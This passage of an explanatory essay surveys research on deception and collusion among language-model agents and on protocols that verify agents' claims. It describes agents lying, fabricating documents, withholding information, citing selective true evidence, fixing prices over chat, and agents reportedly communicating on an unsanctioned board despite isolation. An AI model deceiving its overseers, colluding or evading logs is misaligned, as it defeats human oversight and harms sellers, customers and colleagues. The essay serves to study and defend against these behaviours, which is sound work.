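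The payoffs support part of this explanation. They match what the game would produce if the other agents always ordered the expensive option and Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. Among other Llama agents, it ordered the cheap option almost every time, so its choices depended on which agents it played with. That doesn't prove that it was responding to their announcements in particular. Every agent followed the same rules and sent announcements of the same form, but the rules didn't specify what an announcement committed its sender to.

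The finding on premeditation is less certain because the private plan is also text that a model wrote on request. Shi and colleagues accept that the plan may not reflect the process that produced the action, and they call the premeditation self-reported. The planning prompt also asked each agent separately what it would do and what it would say in public, which invites a strategic player to consider giving different answers. The prompt for the final decision then reminded the agent of its plan. The experiment that assigned the promises used neither step and found little sign of awareness, so the researchers' questions may explain at least part of the contrast.

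### When agents can stay silent

In a third study from the same group, *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the fixed procedure was responsible. They put GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation in which they gathered resources for a settlement. The agents had goals in story form and could write whatever they liked, or nothing. No prompt mentioned deception or strategy. The study covers 6,000 observations, each of one agent in one round, from groups whose goals were aligned, competing or mixed.

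The agents still deceived one another in 28.65% of messages when their goals were aligned, 21.65% when they competed and 19.31% in mixed groups. Outright fabrication became two to seven times as common between the early and late rounds, as the settlement's resources ran down.

Premeditation depended on the agents' goals. When goals were aligned, there were 4.23 impulsive rounds for every premeditated one, so about 19% of these rounds were premeditated. Among competitors, about 80% were premeditated. Premeditation therefore does not require a fixed announcement stage, but the very high rates in the earlier games do not carry over to every setting.

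The form of the deception changed more. In 61% to 93% of the premeditated rounds, depending on the group, the agents sent no deceptive message and instead withheld information, as they had planned. This was impossible in the earlier games, where every agent had to announce an action, so an agent that wanted to hide its intention had to announce a false one.

Anyone who checks messages will find silence harder to deal with than a lie. An agent that says nothing does not violate FIPA's definition of "inform", and it breaks a commitment only if it has promised to report. A protocol can require a report at a certain point, and a conformance check will detect a missing one, but the agent can pass that check with a report that leaves out the important part.

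The high rate among agents with aligned goals is surprising because, under cheap-talk theory, such agents have no motive to mislead each other. The gap between them and the competitors is even larger when counted per opportunity instead of per message, because the competitors withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources. But the theory describes what perfectly rational players can achieve, and language models may make false statements for reasons other than a conflict of interest. A designer therefore cannot assume that agents will report accurately just because they share a goal.

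### From games to deployed agents

These experiments are easy to interpret because the payoffs are stated, so the researchers know exactly what each agent stood to gain and can calculate whether a broken promise helped or harmed the others. A deployed agent rarely has stated payoffs. It may have a vague request, a long history and a user who will be unhappy with a bad result, and few users tell it to maximize its own payout. Shi and colleagues warn against citing their rates as estimates for deployed systems outside the conditions they tested.

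*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied a setting closer to ordinary work. One agent completed 14 consulting tasks for a startup, such as estimating a market and writing a launch plan. Each task built on earlier ones. A supervisor agent gave feedback and decided when the work on each task was good enough. Random events added pressure. For example, part of a survey might go missing or, in the most severe version, all of the original research. After the last task, a separate auditor checked the whole history against a fixed list of signs of deception.

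The amount of deception varied across 11 models and increased with pressure. Some models that looked honest on short tests deceived substantially in the longer work. Xu and colleagues also describe "chains of deception", in which one misstatement leads to others. These chains are visible only when someone reads the tasks together, so a reviewer in the payment protocol that saw one report at a time would miss them.

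This experiment doesn't give a natural rate of lying either, because the researchers chose the events to tempt the agents. Its results also depend on the auditor's judgment, whereas in the games anyone can compare an announcement with the action that followed. But it shows that agents can make false reports without a payoff table or a separate stage for making promises. The rates vary so much with the task, the model and the other agents that a company can't rely on rates from a published game. It would have to test its own combination of agents on its own kind of work and check their reports against independent evidence.

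## Attaching evidence to what agents claim

A report is easier to check against independent evidence if the evidence comes with it. If the worker's "tests passed" came with a record of the test run, made by software the worker doesn't control, the reviewer could check the record instead of deciding whether to believe the worker. Several designs of this kind appeared in 2026.

A digital signature, like the one on an Agent Card, shows who made a statement but not whether it is true, so the worker could sign "tests passed" after watching them fail. Keeping signed statements in a public log helps mainly after a false statement has been made. *RFC 9943* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud et al.), which sets out an internet standard for such logs, says that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable". Even a proof that a particular model produced a particular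 output would not show that the output is true, because a model can run correctly and still produce a false statement, as *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) points out.

An agent's unsupported claims are weak evidence in practice too. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents under realistic constraints and found that they guess, conceal things and fabricate documents.

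### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes a protocol called Proof-Carrying Messages, which assumes that an adversary may fully control the sending agent. A separate service, the signer, holds all the keys. The agent must go to the signer before each tool call, and the signer records the call and its decision to allow, flag or refuse it, or to ask a person.

If the agent ran the tool itself, the signer stores the result as the agent's own report. If a separate program called an executor ran it, the executor sends the result directly to the signer, which marks it as attested. Only the signer can set that mark.

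The signer keeps its records in an append-only log, to which it can add entries but from which nobody can remove or change one unnoticed. It computes a hash, or short digest, of each record, then combines the hashes in pairs until one is left, the root. With four records, the structure looks like this:

```
                    root = H( h12, h34 )
                   /                    \
        h12 = H( h1, h2 )         h34 = H( h3, h4 )
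          /          \              /          \
         h1          h2            h3          h4
```

From time to time the signer signs a checkpoint, which states the number of records and the root. To show that record 3 is in the log, the sender supplies the record with h4 and h12. The receiver computes h3 from the record, h34 from h3 and h4, and the root from h12 and h34, then compares the result with the checkpoint. A different record would give a different root. Even for a log of a million records, the proof needs only about twenty hashes.

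An agent can make four kinds of claim in this way: that a test command succeeded, that a person approved a call, that the agent reached a certain internet host, or that it wrote a file with certain contents. The receiver checks each claim without contacting anyone and gives it one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Proven | The evidence is genuine, and an attested record in it establishes the claim |
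| Unproven | There is no evidence, only the agent's own report, or a record that the receiver cannot match with certainty |
| Failed | The claim is malformed, the evidence is not genuine, or nothing in it supports the claim |

An agent's own report never proves its claim, however often the agent repeats it. But if an honest agent has no better evidence, its claim counts as "unproven" rather than "failed", so the receiver can treat it as testimony instead of a lie.

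Connecting a record to a claim was harder than signing the record. In an early draft, an agent could prove that Alice had approved a call by showing her approval. But agents choose the names of their own calls, so Alice might have approved a harmless file read that the agent had named "refund-81-approved". The current version requires the agent to show the approval, the question Alice answered, and the signer's record of the call that the question was about.

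### A refund request from sender to receiver

In Ghosh's main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81:

1. A asks the signer for a grant, a permission to request refunds on order 81 of up to $200 for the next hour. The signer records this and asks Alice.
2. Alice approves. The signer records her answer and issues the grant with exactly those terms.
3. A writes the refund request and attaches the grant and the claim that Alice approved it. As evidence it adds three records from the log, each with four hashes that connect it to the checkpoint.
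4. The signer confirms that the request comes from A, adds the time and a nonce, and signs everything, including the evidence. It doesn't check whether the claims are true.
5. B checks the signature, confirms that the message is new and addressed to B, and then checks the grant and the evidence. The approval is proven and $120 is within the limit, so B's verdict on the message is "accept".

If A also claims that the refund tests passed but attaches no evidence, the verdict drops to "accept-unproven". If A asks for $500 or changes one of the hashes, B rejects the message. A cannot pose as B, because the signer does not sign under another agent's name.

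Some grants let the holder delegate, but each new grant can only narrow the one before it. B checks the whole chain back to the person who approved it, which adds the limit on delegation that A2A lacks.

### The benchmark

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, 712 of them lies in 16 classes. The lies include invented events, failures reported as successes, records borrowed from another agent's session, expired grants and look-alike web addresses. The tools really ran, and Ghosh labeled each message by what had happened, not by any verifier's verdict. For comparison, he modeled what a receiver could check under plain A2A and under six deployed protocols:

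| What the receiver relies on | Lies accepted, of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | 712 |
| uAgents (messages signed by the sender) | 702 |
| RFC 9421 (signed web requests, with a check for replays) | 682 |
| SCITT (receipts from the kind of log in RFC 9943) | 550 |
| Mastercard Verifiable Intent (signed purchase permissions) | 509 |
| AP2 (signed purchase permissions) | 504 |
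| Proof-Carrying Messages | 10 |

Methods that identify the sender, such as RFC 9421 signatures, catch few lies because a liar can sign a false statement. SCITT's log receipts expose forged evidence, but SCITT has no rule about which record supports which claim, so a sender can attach a genuine record to a false statement. AP2's purchase permissions catch most lies about authority but none about tests, hosts or files. A receiver that applied all three checks would still accept 365 of the lies.

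With Proof-Carrying Messages, the receiver rejected 626 lies, marked 76 "accept-unproven" and accepted 10. The 10 accepted lies all relied on outdated evidence. In five, the sender cited a passing test run even though the code had since changed and the test suite had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited a version of a file that it had since overwritten.

Ghosh built the protocol, the signer software and the benchmark, and also chose the classes of lies. He compared the protocol with models he built from other protocols' specifications, rather than with their software, and most of those protocols were never meant to check claims about tests or files. The benchmark also shaped the protocol. In the first round the receiver accepted 23 of 687 lies, 13 of them for reasons other than stale evidence. Ghosh fixed those weaknesses, added 47 messages and ran the benchmark again. The absence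 of other errors in the final round is therefore weaker evidence for the protocol than it would be if somebody else had written the lies after the repairs.

He reports plainly that the protocol missed both goals he had set, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims that had attested evidence. It proved 76 of 78 such claims. The other two concerned visits to a web page that returned "not found". The executor recorded these visits as failed calls, although the agent had reached the host.

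The figure of ten also assumes that receivers do not act on unproven claims. A receiver that treated "accept-unproven" as "accept" would accept 86 lies, or 12%, and a reviewing agent may well ignore the missing evidence. But refusing every "accept-unproven" message would also mean refusing 12 of the 83 honest messages.

### What a proven claim leaves open

The protocol does not make an agent's intentions trustworthy. If someone takes control of A while it holds Alice's grant, A can request a $120 refund that the customer isn't owed, and every check will pass. Ghosh describes the grant, not the agent, as limiting what can go wrong.

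A proven claim also shows only that something happened, not that it is still true. A receiver can refuse evidence that is above a certain age or that predates the last known change to the code. For a file, it can compare the contents directly. Ghosh has designed an extension in which the sender must include every record from the cited call up to the present, which would reveal a later test failure. Each record adds about one kilobyte.

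Even a current record may establish less than it seems to. "Tests passed" means a certain command ran through an executor and finished without an error. An agent that can edit the test configuration may have set that command to skip every important test.

All of this depends on trusting the signer. Anyone who obtains its key can sign messages as any agent, invent records and issue grants in Alice's name. Outside witnesses can countersign the checkpoints, which makes a rewritten log detectable, but they don't countersign messages or grants. The receiver must also trust the executors to report what they ran.

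This is still much less to trust than a language model together with every web page and email it has read. But if A and B belong to different companies and A's company runs the signer, B is protected if A is hijacked but not if A's company is dishonest.

### Who else could write the record

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) has the service that an agent calls produce the evidence. If an agent makes a payment through a bank, the bank signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The company that operates the agent cannot forge the receipt. But every service has to cooperate, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero. A service could also collude with the operator and sign a false receipt, and an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts.

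Basu's design works without an outside party. The runtime, the software that carries out a model's tool calls, signs a receipt for each call with a key the model cannot read and compares the model's statements with the receipts. Basu inserted errors into 1,200 agent responses and left another 600 clean. The system detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened and 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing. The design suits users who worry that their own agent makes things up. It is less useful between companies, because checking a receipt requires the same secret key that made it, and a dishonest operator would control the runtime that signs the receipts.

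Most systems have neither kind of protection. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness, the software that drives the agent, writes the record. Human and AI readers of such records could often name what had gone wrong, but even the best noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. Comparing the record with a second one, kept outside the harness, showed what the first had left out or added.

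Even a tamper-proof record needs to be checked against a second one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented company that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. Every signature in the agent's log is valid, but the log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four.

An auditor who reads only an agent's log cannot tell whether the agent sent an unapproved email and left it out of the log, or never sent one. Signatures don't help, because omitting the email doesn't change the signatures on the other entries. A gateway that records every email does help, as long as no email can bypass it, its records are accurate, and the agent doesn't control it. The auditor must then trust the gateway too.

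*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a system for tamper-evident agent logs, explicitly excludes complete logging from its goals. One remedy is a trusted counter that numbers every action, so that missing entries can be detected. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) tries to avoid the need for a counter by statistically comparing several incomplete logs. In its main test, the estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 usable trials. But the method relies on six conditions, and its results do not show when one of them fails.

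### True records chosen to mislead

Even if the signer's log is complete, the receiver sees only the records that the sender attaches. This is partly by design. Ghosh's protocol hides the details of each tool call behind a cryptographic commitment, and the sender reveals only the details needed to support a claim. An agent can therefore prove one approval without exposing the rest of its work.

The same freedom lets an agent mislead without saying anything false. Suppose a worker runs an unreliable test suite ten times on the same code, and it fails nine times before it passes. The worker can cite the record of the one successful run to prove that the tests passed. Ghosh's planned extension would not reveal the failures, because it covers only what happened after the cited call.

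Economists have studied when a receiver can infer what a sender is withholding. Suppose a worker's code has a test score that is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. The worker can prove its score or stay silent but cannot fake one, and the payer pays according to the score it expects. If the payer treated silent workers as average, those with scores above 50 would reveal them. The remaining silent workers would then average 25, so those above 25 would reveal theirs, and so on until only the worst had any reason to stay silent. This result is known as unraveling, and *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) traces it to work by Milgrom and Grossman in 1981.

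Unraveling requires the payer to know that the worker has a score to reveal. Suppose instead that half of all workers have no score, for innocent reasons, and the payer can't tell which. A payer that reasons correctly then treats every silent worker as if it had scored about 41, so workers with lower scores do best to stay silent. A protocol can prevent this by requiring the record of every test run, so that a missing record counts against the sender.

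Requiring true statements does not guarantee that the sender loses influence. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) models a sender whose every message must be true but may be vague, such as "the score is between 40 and 100" when it is 45. It finds that the sender may do better or worse under this rule than with cheap talk, depending on the situation.

Language models do not always draw the right conclusion from missing information. Mahmud and colleagues had models play senders and receivers in simulated insurance claims, job applications and used-car sales, where the receiver could check only some statements, on a limited budget. The senders shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as the means of checking changed. In one example, a sender reported a genuine lab test but left out the patient's risk factors. The receiver noticed the omission and assumed the worst about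 the risk factors, but it also took the omission as a sign of severe symptoms, and so judged the claim too favorably.

Agents also mislead with true statements when nobody has told them to persuade anyone. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which AI agents divide up work on behalf of employees. Two employees privately refuse to work with Bob, a colleague who has harassed them, but one of them has to. Their agents have instructions to keep private matters private, while another agent presses them for reasons. Of 135 agents that tried to avoid the assignment, 41 made false claims. Another 66 made no specific false claim but presented a true consideration as if it were the real reason.

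Attached evidence could have exposed many of the 41, but not the 66. In a variant of the experiment, a colleague asks one of the employees, Alice, for a meeting at four o'clock, and Bob then proposes the same time. Alice's agent presented the meeting as a fixed obstacle in eight of ten trials when it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and in two or fewer when it ran on each of three other models. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, her agent usually suggested moving the meeting. An attested calendar record would have supported the excuse, because the meeting was real. The experiment used a single invented workplace, so the rates may not apply elsewhere.

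## Coalitions that keep to the rules

Attached evidence can expose a false claim, but some coalitions don't need to make one. A bid in an auction is an offer, not a statement of fact, so two bidders who agree not to compete can cheat the seller using only valid bids. Stronger cryptography would not help the seller, because bidders can still choose their bids together even under one of the strictest definitions of a secure protocol, which guarantees that an auction handles every bid correctly.

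### An imaginary trusted party

Cryptographers at first defined security by listing requirements, such as a correct result and secrecy for each participant's input, but such a list can easily be incomplete. Canetti's tutorial in Rajsbaum's *ACM SIGACT News Distributed Computing Column 23* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each have a secret bit and want to know whether the two differ. Alice sends her bit to Bob, who announces the answer. The answer is correct for the bits they used, and seeing Alice's bit tells Bob nothing extra, since he could work it out from the answer and his own bit. But Bob sees Alice's bit before he chooses his own, so he can produce whichever answer he likes.

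The alternative is to compare the protocol with an imaginary process in which everyone privately gives their input to a trusted party, which does the task perfectly and privately returns the results. Cryptographers call this trusted party an ideal functionality. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more damage than a dishonest participant could do in the imaginary process.

Alice and Bob's protocol fails this test. Suppose Alice's bit is random and Bob wants the answer to be "different". With a trusted party, he would have to hand over his bit without knowing hers, so he would succeed half the time. In the real protocol, he succeeds every time.

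Canetti (2001), in *Universally Composable Security*, made the comparison precise enough to survive contact with other protocols. His definition uses three imaginary programs. The adversary attacks the real protocol. The simulator tries to achieve the same effects in the ideal process, where it can deal only with the ideal functionality. The environment represents everything outside the protocol, including its users and any other protocols. It chooses the participants' inputs, reads their outputs, exchanges information with the attacker throughout, and finally guesses which of the two processes it has been watching. A protocol π realizes an ideal functionality F if:

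```
for every adversary A there is a simulator S such that
no environment can tell   ( π with A )   from   ( F with S )
```

The environment may do only negligibly better than chance at distinguishing the real protocol from the ideal process. If a simulator can reproduce everything an attack achieves, the attack gained nothing beyond what the ideal process already allowed.

In an earlier version of the definition, the environment supplied inputs at the start and read outputs at the end, but had no contact with the attacker in between. Canetti notes that some natural protocols satisfy that version but become insecure as soon as two runs overlap. Letting the environment and the attacker communicate throughout rules out such protocols, because the environment can carry out the second run itself.

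This extra strictness makes a composition theorem possible. A designer can write a large protocol that calls on an ideal functionality, such as a perfectly private channel, and prove it secure. If every call is then replaced with a real protocol that realizes the functionality, no environment can detect the difference. The theorem holds for any number of simultaneous runs, even alongside protocols unknown to the designer. Guttman and Thayer Fábrega's theorem, by contrast, required the analyst to compare the messages of the protocols involved. Protocols that share something, such as long-term keys, still need an extension of Canetti's theorem, and he leaves the details to other papers.

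### What the ideal process allows

Suppose an auction protocol meets Canetti's standard. Its ideal functionality is a perfect auctioneer who collects sealed bids, applies the rules and announces the result. No bidder can submit a bid in someone else's name, falsify the outcome, or see a rival's bid in time to react to it.

But the perfect auctioneer knows only what the bidders submit. As explained in the tutorial in Rajsbaum's column, nobody can force a dishonest party to use an input someone else has chosen for it, so the ideal process accepts any input. In the framework Canetti builds on, a single adversary also controls all the dishonest parties, choosing their inputs and seeing their outputs.

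The cautious assumption that dishonest participants pool what they know protects honest participants well. A bidder's sealed bid stays secret even if all her rivals share their information. But the coalition also exists in the ideal process against which the protocol is judged, so a protocol can match that process perfectly without doing anything to stop the coalition.

Colluders can count as honest under the definition, which has to hold for whatever inputs the environment gives to honest parties, however those inputs were chosen. Two bidders who agree on their bids beforehand and then run the software exactly as written are formally honest. Similarly, the worker and the reviewer in the payment example could send their messages through a perfect trusted party and still trade approvals.

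### Two bidders and a price of 3

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth 10 to Alice, 8 to Bob and 3 to Carol. If they all bid those amounts, Alice wins and pays 8. If Alice and Bob agree beforehand that Bob will stay out, Alice still wins but pays only 3.

| | Everyone bids truthfully | Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|
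| Winner | Alice | Alice |
| Price the seller receives | 8 | 3 |
| Alice's gain | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Bob's gain | 0 | 0 |
| Carol's gain | 0 | 0 |

Economists call such a coalition a bidding ring. A model checker would find nothing wrong with the auction. Every bid is well-formed and on time, the highest bidder wins, and the price equals the second-highest bid. Even a check that the item went to the person who values it most would pass, because Alice does. The seller has lost 5, but the evidence is Bob's private valuation of 8, which he never sent to anyone. A pattern might show up over many auctions, but this trace looks just like one in which Bob wasn't interested.

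Economists like the second-price auction because it gives a bidder acting alone no reason to misstate what the item is worth. Alice's bid affects only whether she wins, since the highest rival bid sets the price. If the item is worth 10 to her and the highest rival bid is r, winning gains her 10 − r. She therefore wants to win whenever r is below 10 and lose whenever it is above, and bidding 10 ensures both. A mechanism is strategy-proof if telling the truth is each participant's best choice, whatever the others do.

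Group-strategy-proofness, the corresponding property for coalitions, has a strong and a weak form. Under the strong form, no coalition can change its reports so that some member gains and none loses. The second-price auction fails this requirement because Alice gains 5 from the pact and Bob loses nothing. The weak form rules out only changes that make every member better off. The auction meets this requirement as long as members cannot pay one another, because only one of them can win the item and the rest gain nothing.

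A side payment removes that protection too. If Alice gives Bob 2 after the auction, she is still 3 better off than without the pact, and he is 2 better off. The payment happens outside the auction, where the auction's rules do not apply.

The second-price rule, which removes a bidder's reason to lie about her value, also removes Bob's reason to break the pact. To win, Bob would have to outbid Alice's 10 and pay 10 for an item worth 8 to him. In an auction where the winner pays her own bid, Alice would want to bid just over 3, and Bob could then win the item at a profit by bidding 4.

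A seller can limit the loss from collusion without identifying the ring. A minimum price of 6 leaves the price under honest bidding at 8 but raises the ring's price from 3 to 6. However, the item goes unsold if nobody values it at 6 or more.

### Signals inside legal bids

Bidders can sometimes coordinate through their bids without having spoken beforehand. The economists Peter Cramton and Jesse Schwartz documented this in US government auctions of radio spectrum in the 1990s. Companies bid for many regional licenses at once, over many rounds, and could see one another's bids. Some used their bids to tell rivals which licenses to leave alone, or to punish a rival that had competed for a license they wanted. These bids were valid offers, and the auction software accepted them.

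An auctioneer can reduce such signaling by allowing only a few preset bid amounts and hiding who made each bid. But bidders in an open auction are supposed to learn from one another's bids, which can help them judge what a license is worth. Some signaling remains possible as long as a bidder's choices affect what its rivals see.

### Keeping the players apart

Lepinski, Micali and shelat (2005), in *Collusion-Free Protocols*, asked what cryptography could achieve if dishonest participants had no private way to communicate during the run. Their main example is poker, where two players who secretly share information about their hands have a large advantage. In 1985 Claude Crépeau found ways to limit that advantage in poker played by exchanging messages, and asked whether a protocol could eliminate it.

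In the ideal process used to define collusion-free protocols, each player sits in a "Faraday cage" and can communicate only with a trusted dealer. A protocol is collusion-free if it gives dishonest players no more opportunity to coordinate than they would have in this ideal process. Under Canetti's standard, by contrast, a single adversary controls all the dishonest players.

The obvious precaution is to make every message public, but public messages can also carry hidden ones. Previous research had proved that nobody can detect hidden communication in messages that contain enough randomness, and that secure protocols need randomness. Lepinski and colleagues therefore set out to prevent hidden communication instead of detecting it. They split the protocol into two phases:

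1. **Before the game.** The players make all the random choices that the cryptography will need. They could hide messages in this phase, but nobody has cards yet, so they can't exchange anything that they could not have discussed beforehand.
2. **During the game.** Once a player has decided on a move, there is exactly one message that the honest players will accept. Each message comes with a proof that it is the right one, and honest players stop the game if they see anything else. The only choices left are moves in the game.

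The protocol needs physical envelopes as well as mathematics. If a player could choose all his own secret keys, he could tell an accomplice about them in advance, and the accomplice could learn more from his public messages than the honest players could. So at the end of the preparation phase, the players give one another random values in sealed envelopes. Everyone puts their envelopes on the table before anyone receives one. Each player's secrets then depend on at least one value from an honest player, which no accomplice could have known.

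Lepinski and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, a collusion-free protocol using envelopes exists for any game with a finite number of players and stages in which every move is public. They also prove that such a protocol may not exist if the game is not finite, some moves are private, or envelopes are unavailable.

Whether a game has a collusion-free protocol can depend on small details. Poker has one if everyone sees which of their cards the players replace, but not if the others learn only how many cards a player replaces.

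The guarantee does not cover what happens outside the protocol. Players can agree on a strategy beforehand and share what they learned afterwards. During play, they can still signal with a cough or a wink, or through moves the game allows, as the spectrum bidders did. Alice and Bob's ring would survive because they can agree before the auction that one of them will stay out. A collusion-free protocol would be more effective against colluders who need to react to what they learn during play, such as two poker players who have just seen their cards.

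### An honest go-between

Alwen, Katz and colleagues replace the envelopes with a mediator in *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model*. Each participant can communicate only with the mediator, who passes along cryptographic commitments instead of the messages. A commitment fixes a message without revealing it. The mediator makes a new commitment for each recipient, so nothing a sender hides in the original message gets through.

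This method works for any computation, including those with private moves. The proof requires a separate simulator for each dishonest participant, and the simulators cannot communicate with one another, whereas Canetti's definition allows a single simulator for the whole coalition. A participant can still send everyone a single bit by quitting, because the others eventually learn that somebody quit, though not who or when.

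If the mediator is dishonest, colluders can communicate freely through it, but the usual guarantees of privacy and correctness remain. These guarantees require the participants to have authentic copies of one another's public keys, or a mediator that behaves honestly at least while they set up keys. Otherwise, a dishonest mediator could divide the participants into groups and run a separate computation with each.

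Alwen and colleagues describe a real auction with a similar arrangement. An Israeli health fund invited representatives of several insurance companies to its offices, seated each company's team in a separate room, and searched them for phones. An auctioneer went from room to room, reporting the results of each round and collecting the next bids. A server could have done the auctioneer's job, but the separate rooms and phone searches would still have been necessary.

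A company that runs a platform for AI agents could act as such a mediator, and it could choose participants at random from a large pool to make earlier agreements less likely. But the agents would need to have no other way to communicate, which is hard to ensure if they can browse the web or write to shared files. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated a break-in by OpenAI agents in July 2026. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

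### Whether language models bid truthfully

Auction theory describes how a participant should act in its own interest, but a language model may act differently. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, tested this with negotiations and auctions designed to run over A2A and MCP. They wrote the rules of each as constraints on A2A messages, for example requiring every offer to follow the previous one in sequence. A program between the agents checked each message before delivery and returned any that broke a rule.

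In the negotiation task, two agents divided 100 units each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and the other agent had the opposite preferences. Giving each agent all of its preferred good produces a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly produces 300, or 75% of the best possible total. Albayaydh and Zhao ran 30 trials in each condition with two Llama models from Meta. The table shows the average share of the best total in successful negotiations, with the standard deviation, a measure of how much results varied, in parentheses:

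| Condition | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75.3% (10.2) | 76.1% (9.3) |
| Structured messages, no checks | 75.8% (15.2) | 83.5% (6.6) |
| Structured messages with checks | 78.2% (8.3) | 82.8% (5.8) |

The checks made both models' results more consistent but barely changed the averages, which rose slightly for the smaller model and fell slightly for the larger one. This is roughly what one would expect from a program that looks for broken rules, since a poor deal can still follow all of them.

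The auction task used the second-price rule with three bidders, who valued the item at 90, 65 and 40. The bidder who valued it most won in all 30 trials with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100.

Albayaydh and Zhao rightly conclude that a mechanism's guarantee does not automatically carry over to the agents that use it. The auction was strategy-proof in both cases, because that is a property of its rules, but the smaller model did not follow the strategy that those rules make best. In these trials its mistakes probably cost nothing, since any bid above 65 would have won at the same price if the other bidders were truthful. But a bid of 75 would have given up a gain of 10 against a rival bidding 80, and a bid of 100 would have won at a loss of 5 against a rival bidding 95.

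An operator who looked only at who won would have judged the two models equally good. Replacing one with the other could change how the agents bid without affecting who won. The evidence covers only two older models, and in a third task, where three agents divided up jobs, only one of 24 trials succeeded.

Albayaydh and Zhao's auction rules require that no bidder sees another's bid early, that each revealed bid matches an earlier commitment, and that the winner pays the correct price. A bidding ring can satisfy all three rules, but the researchers did not test coalitions. They acknowledge that their checks cannot detect manipulation in free text that keeps to the required format. The checks also have no text to examine when a bidder stays out of the auction.

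### Price-fixing over an optional chat

Economists studied coalitions of pricing programs before agents could negotiate over A2A. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported that pricing agents built on language models reached prices above the competitive level in simulated markets. Nobody had told the agents to collude, and they could not message one another.

A later experiment with models from 2025, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, let the agents talk. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds. Each had instructions to maximize its own profit and could message other traders or stay silent. The prompts did not mention coordination.

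Agents built on each of the tested models used the chat to fix prices in at least some games. Sellers proposed minimum prices, urged one another not to undercut them, and took turns getting the best trades. Another language model, o3, scored the record of each game from 0 to 10 for illegal conduct. The score was 7 or more in 75% of games for Grok 4, 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for Grok 3 Beta. When sellers couldn't message one another, some made arrangements with individual buyers instead.

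The protocol allowed all of these messages. Price-fixing among competitors is illegal in many countries, but the simulated market had no rule against it, and the experiment did not test whether a stated ban would have stopped the agents.

The percentages are less solid than the quoted messages, some of which plainly propose fixing prices. The percentages depend on one model's judgment of what counts as illegal, and that model also faulted buyers and sellers for agreeing on a price with each other, which is ordinary bargaining in many markets. The results don't show how much prices rose compared with games without chat. The experiment is therefore good evidence that agents will propose a cartel when profit is their only goal, but little evidence of how much their cartels cost anyone.

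### Measuring collusion by what it costs

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, measure the cost directly. They study teams that are supposed to cooperate, such as software engineers' agents dividing up tickets, or hospital departments scheduling patients. Each task has a formula, F, that scores how well the whole team has done. A coalition of two or more agents is collusive if its choices lower that score by at least some amount Δ:

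```
F( result without collusion )  −  F( result with the coalition's choices )   ≥   Δ
```

In practice, the baseline is the result the same team reaches under normal conditions, because agents often miss the best possible result even when they are all trying to reach it.

In the ticket task, each agent chooses at most one ticket. The team's score rises with the number and priority of tickets it covers, and falls when a ticket goes to an agent poorly suited to it or when two agents choose the same one. An agent that takes the easiest ticket and leaves the hard ones to others breaks no rule but may lower the score.

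The researchers also measure who benefits. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The coalition's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus its own. A language model also rates the messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

To see what agents would do without encouragement, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen members of a team a private channel. The prompts described it neutrally and asked for nothing but cooperation with the team. In a second condition, the prompt told the pair to maximize their joint reward. The researchers compared both with teams that had only a public channel, using 19 models:

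| Change from teams with no private channel | Neutral prompt | Told to favor the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher for collusion | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Random variation alone would push about half of the models above zero, so 11 out of 19 is weak evidence of an effect. The average gain in advantage under the neutral prompt was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the private channel may have had no effect on advantage. It affected the agents' messages more clearly than their actions, reliably raising the average message rating by 0.51 points.

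That result is weaker evidence of bad intentions than it may seem. In one example under the neutral prompt, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which is what the team needs. Some of the increase in the ratings may reflect ordinary teamwork conducted in private. The private channel also gave the pair more room to communicate, and Nakamura and colleagues say they cannot separate this from the effect of secrecy.

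GPT-4.1 mini showed a change in behavior. When the researchers reran it with 50 random starting points instead of 10, the private channel increased the pair's advantage by an average of 2.18. They call the result exploratory because they chose this model after it stood out in the smaller test.

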